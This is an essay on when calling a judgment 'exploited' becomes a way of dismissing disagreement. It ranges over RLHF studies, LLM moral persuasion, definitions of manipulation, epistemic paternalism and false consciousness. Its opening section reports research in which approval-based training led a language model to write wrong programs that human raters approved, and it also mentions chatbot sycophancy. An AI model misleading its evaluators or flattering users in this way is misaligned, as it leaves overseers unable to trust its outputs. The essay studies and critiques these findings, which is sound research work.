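# When calling a judgment exploited becomes a way to dismiss disagreement

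## What it means to call a judgment exploited when nothing can check it

People give verdicts when they rate a chatbot's answer, vote for a candidate, choose between two products, or call an act right or wrong. Other people try to influence these verdicts, and AI systems trained to win approval now influence them too. Influence can give a person better grounds for judging, or it can work through a weakness in how the person judges, such as haste, vanity or a habit of trusting whatever sounds fluent. An adversarial input is one that produces a verdict by exploiting such a weakness, and that verdict is an exploited judgment.

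Calling a judgment exploited gives people a reason to set it aside. The charge is sometimes true and sometimes easy to prove, but people can also make it to avoid answering a judgment they dislike. How easily an onlooker can tell these cases apart depends mostly on whether there is ground truth, meaning a way to check the judgment that does not depend on anyone's judgment of the same question.

### Code that fails its tests

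Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect evaluations of a model's outputs from people called raters, train a second model to imitate those evaluations, and adjust the first model until it scores well with the second. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well raters judge a model before and after such training.

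The researchers' programming experiment used problems with about 34 automated tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every one. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, raters had relied on two or three simple tests per program, so during training the researchers simulated a rater with a crude rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests.

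After the training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, while the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the rise did not come from less effort. But those programs were harder to read, and many wrong ones passed every test that a student wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness in training, people mistook the resulting model's wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

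It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems before the model saw them. It also capped the length of the programs, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. In a companion experiment on questions about stories, the model usually saw too little of the story to answer at all. When the critics repaired one version of that experiment and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had shown no gain. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The effect is probably inflated, but the students still approved programs that failed their tests, and both sides could argue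 productively about why because they could recompute the accuracy.

Even with ground truth, a wrong judgment is not necessarily an exploited one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers assertions, which are lines of code stating what must hold of a function's result. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases (roughly 4 out of 5). Nobody had trained the model that wrote the assertions to fool these programmers; some of the mistakes were just hard to see. Tests can show that a rater was wrong, but showing that something exploited the rater takes a further comparison, like the one Wen and colleagues made between a model before and after training.

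### A moral argument that changes someone's mind

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, put a moral question, the trolley problem, to 130 people in two versions. In one, the participant can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley, which kills one person and saves five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. After each answer, participants read a counterargument from ChatGPT for the opposite side. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. Everyone received counterarguments, so these figures include anyone who would have changed their answer just from being asked again.

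It is unclear whether ChatGPT exploited these people or convinced them. Older participants with lower cognitive scores were more likely to come round to the counterargument in the footbridge case, which looks like the effect of a weakness. But people who had found the question difficult, or had little confidence in their first answer, also moved more, as one would hope of someone weighing an argument honestly. The researchers chose the dilemmas because they have no objectively correct answer, and their subtitle is an open question: cognitive offloading, meaning the use of a tool to lighten mental work, or susceptibility to persuasion?

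A cleaner experiment doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on the same underlying model, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (utilitarianism). They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. The groups started level, but afterwards each had moved towards its own chatbot's principles, and the gaps between them were close to one standard deviation. Two weeks later, with no further contact, gaps of 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations remained.

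This is good evidence that the chatbots caused the change. It is much weaker evidence of exploitation, because students whom a university randomly assigned to a Kantian or a utilitarian tutor might well come to differ in the same way, and few people would say they had been exploited. The persistence of the change doesn't help show exploitation either. Lyu and colleagues take it as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, which is what we would expect a fortnight after either a sound lesson or a successful manipulation.

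Wen and colleagues could measure how often people approved wrong answers because they knew which answers were wrong. For the trolley problem, nobody can sort the answers into right and wrong beforehand, so researchers can count how many people changed their minds but not how many changed them for the worse. The answer a person gave before talking to ChatGPT isn't correct just because it came first.

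### Whether values can have adversarial examples

The language of exploitation comes partly from machine learning, where an adversarial example is an input that a system gets wrong despite doing well on ordinary inputs. In the best-known cases, altering an image too slightly for a person to notice changes the label a classifier assigns. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a simpler experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. It made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes, cutting inside the small sphere or outside the large one, so misclassified points had to exist. Random sampling was very unlikely to find them, but a deliberate search could. Those points were indisputably errors,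 because the radius determines which sphere a point belongs to.

In December 2018 Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, proposed that human values have the same defect. People's sense of what is good developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and he saw no reason to expect it to hold up outside them. An AI system that sincerely tried to help might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer pleasures that some part of their motivation could not refuse. It might also answer a request for moral arguments with ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also worried that people would use AI to change other people's values on purpose. He thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily measure whether the target has been persuaded, while it is unclear how defenders can tell manipulation from useful discussion. He still included the problem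 in his 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*.

A commenter on the 2018 post noted that an image classifier is wrong when it departs from the facts or from human judgment, but that if the aim is to align AI with a person's values, those values are the standard. The commenter asked what they could depart from. Dai replied that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random beyond it, and that it seems wrong to treat the random part as what the person really wants. The commenter answered that a strange ordering of two alien situations would not be wrong according to the values that produced it. Dai admitted that he had no definitive answer, but pointed to the intuition that some values are less arbitrary than others. For example, values that someone learned as a child about familiar situations seem less arbitrary than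 a value created by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

His answer works best in extreme cases, such as a preference caused by a cosmic ray, which few people would defend. It helps much less with the trolley problem, where philosophers have long defended both answers and neither looks like noise. Dai's examples of people successfully exploiting other people's judgment were Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, and most readers had made up their minds about all three before anyone explained them as exploited judgment.

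In the same exchange he said he would not want to corrupt the values of people who roughly share his moral and philosophical outlook. But if someone's values were very likely wrong (his examples included wanting to maximise the complexity of the universe, or the glory of one's god), he might be all right with trying to manipulate them, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. This is a hedged comment in an informal discussion, and partly a point about self-defence. Still, it shows how easily someone who warns that anyone's values might be open to attack can come to protect others' values according to how closely they resemble his own. He had only his own philosophical judgment to establish that the other values were wrong.

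### Definitions of manipulation

A good definition of manipulation might substitute for the ground truth used to check code, if it let observers recognise a manipulative influence by how it operates, without knowing the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most attempts at a definition into three families, all of which face counterexamples.

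On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. That fits subliminal advertising, but people notice nagging and guilt trips and still call them manipulative. If the account is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it also counts graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. A second account treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which fits nagging well but leaves out deceit. A third treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or a bad reason. Philosophers who favour this account disagree about who decides that the reason is bad. Claudia Mills holds that the manipulator must know it is bad, while Jason Hanna holds that it must be bad in fact.

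Whether the definition is useful without ground truth depends on how that disagreement is resolved. If the test is the manipulator's own opinion of the reason, an observer needs to know only what the manipulator believed. But then a sincere fanatic manipulates nobody, and it is unclear how the definition applies to a language model. If the reason must actually be bad, the observer has to know which reasons are good, which is the question nobody could check.

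In the trolley experiment, ChatGPT openly contradicted what the participant had just said, gave reasons and made no threats, so its counterarguments count as neither pressure nor a way of bypassing reason. Whether they were trickery depends on whether they were bad arguments, and judging that would require settling the trolley problem.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation along four lines: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Knowing a system's incentive or intent doesn't tell us whether a particular judgment is sound. Researchers can measure covertness by asking people whether the system influenced them, but the question itself may prompt a yes. Measuring harm requires a baseline, and if the baseline is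 the person's earlier state, every change of mind counts as harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues found no consensus definition but still thought precautions against manipulation were probably warranted. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, doubts that a sharp definition exists, because he thinks influences lie on a continuum with no clear line between the manipulative and the rest.

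### From disagreement to dismissal

When there is neither an answer key nor a settled definition, people can slide from disagreeing with a verdict to discarding it. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. This verdict differs from mine. Anyone can observe that, and it needs no further evidence.
2. The difference needs explaining. So it does, but it is a difference between two verdicts, and either could be the one that went astray. Looking for the fault only in the other person's requires independent evidence.
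3. Exploitation explains it. This requires independent evidence as well: that there was an adversarial input, and that the person would have judged otherwise without it. Ordinary error explains differences too, and so do different information, different values and a good argument.
4. So the verdict does not count. This follows only in a weak sense. A trick can lead someone to the right answer, so exploitation removes the verdict's value as evidence and leaves open whether it is correct.

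When a student approved a failing program, the automated tests provide the evidence needed for the second step, and the comparison between models provides much of what is needed for the third. There is no evidence for the second step when a participant changed sides on the footbridge dilemma.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that adversarial inputs produced 100 out of 1,000 verdicts. The person diagnosing exploitation disagrees with 80 of those 100, and with 360 of the other 900, since people differ for ordinary reasons. If disagreement is their only test for exploitation, they throw out 440 verdicts, of which 360, about 82%, were not exploited. They also keep the 20 exploited verdicts they agree with.

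Wrongful discounting means treating a sound verdict as exploited, and a missed exploit means treating an exploited verdict as sound. Anyone who tries to avoid one entirely will commit more of the other, and without ground truth nobody can count how often either happens.

Three acts that people tend to perform together are worth separating. A diagnosis is the claim that a particular verdict was exploited. Discounting gives the verdict less weight, or none, because of the diagnosis. Overriding puts someone else's verdict in its place. If an approved program fails its tests, a developer can quickly do all three, dropping the approval from the training data and recording the program as wrong. With the trolley problem, discounting a verdict doesn't supply a replacement, and anyone who supplies one is giving another opinion.

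### Whose verdicts, and what to do about them

Users of AI products, raters, and the public have the most at stake. A company or its critics may attribute users' approval to flattery, as happened in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4o. Raters may never learn that a developer has filtered out their judgments. Courts and officials can act on a diagnosis of exploited judgment for all voters and citizens at once.

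People who would discount exploited judgments worry most about exploits that go unnoticed. If a system learns to win approval by exploiting people's weaknesses, and that approval still counts, the system will keep being rewarded for exploiting them. Some of these people also defend epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with what people hear or how they inquire, without their consent, so that they judge better.

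Others would give no authority to the diagnosis that a judgment has been exploited. They point out that the diagnosis is weakest where nothing can check it, and that whoever has the power to act on it will usually be the stronger party. Critics have long made the same complaint about theories of false consciousness, on which a social order gives people a mistaken view of their own interests. Under this position, however, real exploits go uncorrected, including those that an experiment could have exposed.

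A third position allows us to call a judgment exploited under some conditions, chiefly that the evidence must concern how people reached the judgment and must not rest on what they judged. Lyu and colleagues' experiment with two chatbots comes close to providing such evidence, because random assignment showed what moved people without anyone having to say which judgment was right. Outside an experiment, hardly anyone can see how the same people would have judged without the input.

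## The case for protecting people's judgment without asking them

Trial judges regularly keep relevant evidence from juries. They may exclude hearsay, a defendant's past crimes or testimony about his character, on the grounds that jurors would give such evidence too much weight. Nobody asks the jurors whether they would rather hear everything. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman made this practice his main example of epistemic paternalism, and it remains the standard example in defences of the idea.

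### Evidence that juries never hear

People should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, and gather more when it takes almost no effort. So it seems that anyone who controls another person's evidence should share whatever is relevant. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), Joshi quotes Goldman's wording of that rule and notes that the judge breaks it on purpose.

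Goldman judged practices such as keeping a defendant's old convictions from a jury by whether they lead people to the truth. If juries that never learn of the convictions separate the guilty from the innocent more reliably than juries that do, the judge has improved their judgment by withholding that evidence. Goldman also wanted grounds for thinking that whoever controls the evidence is an expert.

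Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, their introduction to a collection of essays, suggest that people who take on a role such as juror, or scientist in a blind trial, thereby agree that others may withhold information from them. If so, the jury is a poor example of acting without consent. The orthodox account is that rules excluding evidence exist to prevent jury error, but Dufraimont (2008) notes that scholars have criticised this account and offered others. Joshi points out that courts also have to think about incentives, since admitting illegally obtained evidence would encourage the police to break the law. So the fact that courts exclude evidence is little help in judging whether exclusion makes verdicts more accurate, which Goldman's argument requires us to measure.

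### Why people might not correct themselves

In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), a book-length defence of protecting people's judgment without asking them, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that simply offering advice to people who reason badly won't work, because people overestimate their own reasoning. They can see why others should take advice or use reasoning aids, but they tend to make an exception for themselves. The people who most need the help are therefore likely to turn it down.

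The opening chapter of *Epistemic Paternalism* reviews the psychology behind this. Experienced flight instructors noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one, and wrongly concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. An unusually good or bad landing will usually be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor says. Experiments have also found that the sum a plaintiff asks for pulls mock juries' awards towards it.

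Ahlstrom-Vij does not treat every mental shortcut as a bias. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which an urn holds 90% white balls and 10% black, and two people must predict the colour of the next ball drawn. One inspects every ball, predicts white and is right 90% of the time. The other draws a single ball and predicts that the next will match it, which succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time with much less effort. Evidence that a voter or a rater relied on a crude shortcut is therefore not enough to show that their judgment was exploited, because the shortcut may not have led them astray.

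If people are overconfident about their own reasoning, so are those who propose to interfere, and they too will tend to think that the warnings apply to others. The defence therefore needs conditions on when interference is justified, and Ahlstrom-Vij gives two.

The alignment condition requires that the other reasons bearing on an interference, such as justice or welfare, either favour it or are neutral. Hiding a defendant's record from jurors plausibly meets this condition, because a more accurate verdict is also a fairer one. Ahlstrom-Vij's example of an interference that fails it is a government controlling the media and schools so completely that it can impose the most reliable scientific methods everywhere and remove all misleading information. Citizens might be very well informed, but there would be strong independent reasons against giving any government that power. He prefers this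 condition to weighing benefits against drawbacks because it is often unclear how to compare a gain in accuracy with a loss of another kind.

The burden-of-proof condition requires whoever interferes to have good evidence that the people affected will end up better informed. A judge who wanted to stop jurors from hearing the plaintiff's figure could cite the mock-jury experiments. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* describes a case that would fail this condition. Someone believes that a malevolent force reverses whatever he tells people, so he tells them that smoking is harmless to convince them that it is harmful. He means well, but he has no good reason to expect this to work.

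Bullock accepts a requirement of this kind but thinks the alignment condition is too strict. She imagines a pregnant woman, Daphne, who no longer wants the results of a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease. The results are good, and Daphne is growing more anxious for no reason. Telling her would override her wishes, so there is a reason against it and the condition forbids it, yet it seems right to tell her. Bullock adds that there is always this kind of reason against interfering with people for their own sake, because people have a claim to decide what concerns only themselves. The objection has less force for juries, whose verdicts mainly affect someone else. Votes also mainly affect other people, so this reply makes it easier to justify interfering with what voters hear.

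### AI systems that do not simply follow preferences

Two papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI. Neither presents its proposal as epistemic paternalism, but both hold that what people approve of in the moment is a poor guide to how a system should treat them.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people say they want accurate and honest answers but reward agreeable ones. Majorities also get things wrong. The median respondent in rich countries underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of survey respondents said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. The paper also cites the 68% of Europeans who agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but this is weaker evidence, because someone can believe that and deplore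 it.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no user's or majority's preference can lower. The system should aim for competence, meaning it solves the person's problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not violate these constraints to get a better result. For example, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond this minimum, they want systems to adapt to local conventions and to present a range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

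Kazeev and Phan also forbid lying to people for their own good. A system trained purely on outcomes could learn that patients are more likely to stick to a treatment when its chances are overstated. They regard this as the counterpart of sycophancy, which deceives people to win approval rather than to get results, and their honesty constraint rules out both. The system may still choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor would.

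Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the point that preferences are not fixed in the first place. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the two figures carry the same information. If the way a question is put partly creates the answer, a system cannot just read off what people want. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how a system may change people over time:

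- It should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- People should still endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
- The system should shift their preferences only so far and so fast.
- It should not add to their factual errors.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The limit on shifting preferences applies to the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have after using the system and those expected under some baseline, such as lessons from a human tutor. This distance must stay below a fixed maximum at every step, and its sum over the whole period must stay within a separate maximum. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

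### What remains when there is no truth to gain

Goldman's standard is easiest to apply where someone can check the answer, as with a program that passes or fails its tests. It is harder to apply to juries, because usually nobody can check whether a particular defendant committed the crime. But there is still a correct answer, so researchers can stage mock trials where they know it, measure how often juries get it right with and without a type of evidence, and apply the result to real trials that are similar enough. They can therefore measure the benefit of a rule about that evidence, even though nobody can measure its effect on any one verdict.

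Neither method works for a disputed moral question. Suppose a platform hides an argument, and as a result 30 out of 100 people answer "permissible" instead of "wrong". Accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points if the act is permissible and fallen by 30 if it is wrong. Goldman's demand for an expert is no easier to meet, because the best evidence of expertise is a record of being right.

Part of the case still holds. Moral verdicts often rest partly on factual beliefs, which can be checked. About 30% of adults worldwide think that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, according to figures that Kazeev and Phan cite, and there is evidence that it harms children's development. Someone who corrects a parent's belief about those harms can measure how much more accurate the belief becomes and leave the moral conclusion to the parent. Inconsistent answers can also be informative.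 If a person accepts a treatment described by its survival rate but refuses the same treatment described by its death rate, the wording has affected at least one of the answers. That is a reason to ask again more carefully, but it doesn't show which answer to keep. Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence doesn't require knowing which judgment is correct, because it limits how much people change, whatever the direction.

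Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the cap protects existing preferences that reflect addiction or discrimination too. Deciding to intervene in those cases takes a further judgment about which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran also apply their rule about errors only to matters of fact, not to moral disagreement.

Kazeev and Phan's floor seems unable to do all they claim for it. They defend it by saying that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness can each be judged against something outside people's preferences, while values such as those about gender roles cannot. Yet they also expect the floor to keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation. If a system described a caste's marriage rules accurately and honestly, none of the four standards would seem to require it to condemn them. Most readers will agree that it should, but they will be making a moral judgment rather than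 measuring anything.

A defender of epistemic paternalism might appeal to what is good for the person instead of to truth. Bullock argues that this leads to a dilemma. If better beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it will sometimes justify leaving people worse informed. Doctors could deceive patients with placebos, and officials could exaggerate the dangers of drugs, if this made people's lives better. If better beliefs are valuable in themselves, their value looks too small to justify interfering. In her example, someone secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in physics, and the sleeper has a legitimate complaint even if he learns quantum mechanics.

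The best reply is probably to accept the first half of the dilemma, as Patrick Bondy does in Bernal and Axtell's collection. He defends epistemic paternalism as a form of general paternalism and values knowledge for the other goods it brings. A defender could then add a ban on deception like Kazeev and Phan's, to rule out the placebos and the scare stories. But he would have to say what is good for people, and people in a moral dispute may disagree about that.

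### How correcting one belief can distort another

Joshi's objection applies even when withholding evidence would correct a false belief. People combine each new piece of evidence with everything else they know, so withholding it to correct one belief may damage another. He calls these effects epistemic spillovers.

He illustrates them with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, who was about to report Wadsworth for insurance fraud. Mustard wants Peacock to reach the same conclusion, but thinks she is prejudiced against Scarlett because of Scarlett's bitter divorce from Green. So he doesn't tell her that Scarlett left the mansion that evening, and Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But Peacock knows, as Mustard does not, that Scarlett works for an insurance company and has large gambling debts. If she had known that Scarlett left, she would also have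 worked out that Scarlett was part of the fraud.

In a more practical example, a conservative doubts that climate change is serious until a campaigner plays up the green jobs that climate policy could create. If the policy requires real sacrifices of growth, she now has a correct belief about the climate and a mistaken one about the cost of protecting it. Joshi offers this as a simplified illustration, not a finding about any campaign.

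Expertise is of limited help, because experts know narrow fields and public questions cut across many. A climate scientist who withholds a finding has to guess how it would affect people's views about economics, a field in which she may not be an expert. She must also guess what her audience already knows, and Joshi cites research showing that political partisans often misjudge what the other side believes.

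The obvious reply is that leaving people alone has spillovers too. If Peacock had heard everything and wrongly concluded that Scarlett was the killer, she would have drawn other false conclusions from that. Joshi answers that people mostly handle evidence well, so withholding it will usually do more harm than good. This is plausible in general, but less so for an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. How much the objection matters therefore depends on what someone proposes to block. Hiding an argument or a fact removes something that might have mattered elsewhere, but a chatbot's flattery gives people little to reason from.

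Joshi allows exceptions, including juries. The one question a jury must decide matters far more than any side effect on the jurors' other beliefs, and they can look into whatever they like after the trial. In other cases, he prefers a method from the philosopher Endre Begby, in which the expert mentions the misleading evidence and explains that researchers have already taken it into account.

### Who would have the power to do it

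In *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism*, Aird (2022) assumes that interference is sometimes justified and asks who could carry it out on a large scale. Aird's example is false information about Covid-19, such as the story that 5G towers spread the virus. Removing it from public view might work, but only governments and very large companies can do that, and they are the institutions people have most reason not to trust with control over information. Aird concludes that nobody can safely use the policy, and cites Goldman's own warning that history gives reasons to be "very cautious about state control of information".

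There is limited evidence that removal works. Aird cites a finding that the sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by 75% after Facebook banned advertising by fake-news sites. A drop in sharing doesn't show whether people became better informed, which is what Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof concerns.

Aird goes too far in concluding that nobody can effectively combat such falsehoods. Even if governments and companies shouldn't remove false claims, others can still rebut them, and Aird cites research suggesting that fact-checking and similar prompts can help.

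A defender can also dispute the premise that powerful institutions are unfit to protect people's judgment, because a court is a branch of the state. People tolerate a court's control over evidence partly because judges follow published rules and lawyers on both sides can object and appeal. A platform could adopt similar rules, with an independent body to hear appeals. The limits on time and subject would be harder to copy, since a trial ends and a campaign to keep the public from believing something may have no natural end.

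## False consciousness and adapted preferences

Theories of false consciousness hold that the social arrangements people live under can make them wrong about their own interests, and that this mistake helps keep those arrangements in place. This can happen without anyone showing them an adversarial input or trying to fool them. The diagnosis can therefore apply to most of what someone thinks about work, marriage or politics, whereas a charge of manipulation usually concerns a single vote or rating.

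### Engels's letter and Lukács's theory

The phrase "false consciousness" is older than Marxism. The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy wrote in 1817 of desires that form "a false and blind consciousness" in us, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He meant that people see what they want to see. The Marxist usage goes back to Friedrich Engels's letter of 14 July 1893 to the historian Franz Mehring. Engels wrote there that an ideologist thinks consciously but "with a false consciousness", because he does not know what really moves him and supposes that his ideas come only from earlier ideas.

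Engels gave Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who wanted states to control trade, as one example of false consciousness. People took it as the discovery of a truth that had always held, while Engels thought it reflected changed economic facts. If better thinking were enough, he joked, Richard the Lionheart could have introduced free trade instead of going on crusade and spared everyone five hundred years of misery.

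Engels was describing intellectuals and did not mention workers who misjudge their interests. He was also explaining where ideas come from, and an idea's origin does not show that it is false. Smith may have been right about free trade even if economic change explains why people came to agree with him.

The Hungarian philosopher Lukács (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, applied the idea to whole classes. He took one example from Marx, who thought that workers produce more value than they get back in wages. Because the wage appears to pay for the whole working day, all of the labour seems paid, whereas a slave's labour seems entirely unpaid even though the owner returns part of it as food and shelter. On this view the economy itself creates the illusion, so people can fall for it without being stupid or lied to. Capitalists suffer from false consciousness too, since accepting an adequate theory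 of economic crises would require them to see society from another class's standpoint. Lukács warned against simply pronouncing people's views false, and wanted historians to work out why those views seemed right to those who held them.

Lukács defined class consciousness as the reactions that would be appropriate and rational for people in a given economic position. He called these reactions "imputed" and said they are neither the sum nor the average of what members of the class think. By this definition, a survey of workers cannot reveal the consciousness of the working class, and somebody else has to infer it. Weekly Worker's *Scenes from history* quotes his 1967 explanation that he had meant the same thing as Lenin in *What Is to Be Done?*, which argued that socialist consciousness must reach workers from outside their economic struggle. Lukács also conceded that, as he had presented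 it, imputed consciousness could turn into revolutionary action only by a miracle.

### A power that prevents complaints

The social theorist Steven Lukes gave the idea of false consciousness its best-known modern form. *Power* (Lukes 2005) reprints his short 1974 book with two new chapters that defend and correct it. Lukes was arguing against political scientists who measured power by observing disputes. Robert Dahl, for example, studied New Haven in the 1950s by recording whose proposals won in disagreements over matters such as urban renewal. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people also keep some issues from reaching a decision.

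Lukes thought that both approaches missed cases in which nobody complains. He argued that power has a third dimension, which shapes what people believe and want so that they accept their role "in the existing order of things". They may be unable to imagine a different order, or may think that God ordained the existing one. A researcher who looks for conflict then finds none and mistakes their silence for agreement.

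Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's colleagues, warned in 1963 that if analysts may assign "real" interests to a class, they can charge it with false consciousness whenever it disagrees with them. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, researchers cannot tell whether power held them back or the theory was wrong.

Lukes accepts that the claim needs evidence that people would have thought or acted differently without the exercise of power, and evidence of how that power had its effect. His best case is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equal pollution. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to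 discourage people from raising the issue. When campaigners did approach the company's executives, the executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities fitted this account, since air pollution tended to make little headway as an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

As Lukes says, the case is unusually favourable. Hardly anyone disputes that being poisoned is bad for people, and East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done. The case is good evidence that a company can keep an issue out of politics without taking any action, but much weaker evidence that the company changed what Gary's residents wanted. They may have wanted clean air all along but thought that asking for it was futile, or feared for their jobs.

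When no such comparison is available, Lukes looks at what people do when the pressure eases. He cites the reactions of Czechs in 1968, when the Communist authorities relaxed their control, and India's Untouchables, at the bottom of the caste order, who at various times converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism because these religions taught equality. He calls this kind of evidence indirect and never conclusive.

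By 2005 Steven Lukes had narrowed what he meant by false consciousness to the power to mislead people, and he no longer wanted the term to imply privileged access to the truth. This power includes censorship and disinformation, making a convention look like a fact of nature, and hiding from people where their desires come from. He insisted that it is only ever partly effective. He did not think the idea was inherently condescending, because John Stuart Mill had applied it to Victorian women, whose whole education taught them that submission was their nature, while recognising that a growing number of them saw through it.

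Lukes returned to the subject in his 2011 essay "In Defense of 'False Consciousness'". The legal scholar Harcourt (2011), in *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, Through Foucault, to the Present*, called the defence forceful, but objected that it treats false consciousness and "truth regimes" as mutually exclusive, when he thinks the two ideas have a family resemblance. A truth regime, in Michel Foucault's work, is the set of rules by which a society decides what counts as true. A defender of false consciousness has reason to keep the two ideas apart, because if every society merely has its own regime, nobody can say that power has led people away from the truth.

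The narrower version is most convincing when the mistake is factual. Leiter (2025), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, distinguishes mistakes about a person's intrinsic interests, the things worth having for their own sake, from mistakes about extrinsic interests, the means of getting them. Suppose a worker wants higher pay and opposes a union because he believes unions lower wages. Wage data may show he is wrong by his own standards. But if he says loyalty to his employer matters more to him than pay, no data will show he is wrong, and calling his view false consciousness raises Polsby's objection again.

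Explaining how people are misled is also hard. Kogelmann (2025), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, takes up the objection that critical theorists have no account of how the ruling class's ideas come to dominate. In Gary, Crenson could point to a company and describe what its executives did. People can less often do this for broader claims about a society's beliefs.

### The fox and the grapes

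In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour to illustrate what he called adaptive preference formation. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and the mind reduces the discomfort by ceasing to want it, without the person deciding to do this or noticing it. Elster contrasted this with the deliberate efforts of Stoics and Buddhists to want less, and with changes in taste that come from learning something. Two people may therefore be equally content with very little even though only one of them has an adaptive preference.

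This account has an advantage over Lukács's theory because it concerns how the preference arose and requires no view about whether grapes are worth eating. It also suggests what evidence to look for. If the fox calls the grapes sweet as soon as someone brings a ladder, he probably called them sour because he couldn't reach them. If he still refuses them, he may never have liked grapes.

Elster doubted that rulers could produce such contentment on purpose. He thought states of mind like resignation arise only as by-products of other things, and that trying to induce them defeats itself, much as trying to fall asleep keeps a person awake. Lukes replies that this is far from obvious, and that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. His lecture *Power, Truth and Epistemic Closure* (2018) develops the second point, listing habit, loyalty and deference among the ways people come to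 comply willingly without anyone manipulating them. The reply is reasonable, but it stretches the idea of an exploited judgment. If neither the powerful nor their subjects know what is happening, calling the result exploitation means only that it suits one side.

The economist Amartya Sen supported the idea with survey data, which Lukes repeats. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health. Only 2.5% of the widows did, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. That leaves 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows who called themselves ill, so nearly all of the gap comes from the vaguer answer, which depends most on what a person expects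 from life. Doctors could in principle have examined these widows, so there was ground truth about their illnesses, even if there was none about how much illness a person ought to put up with.

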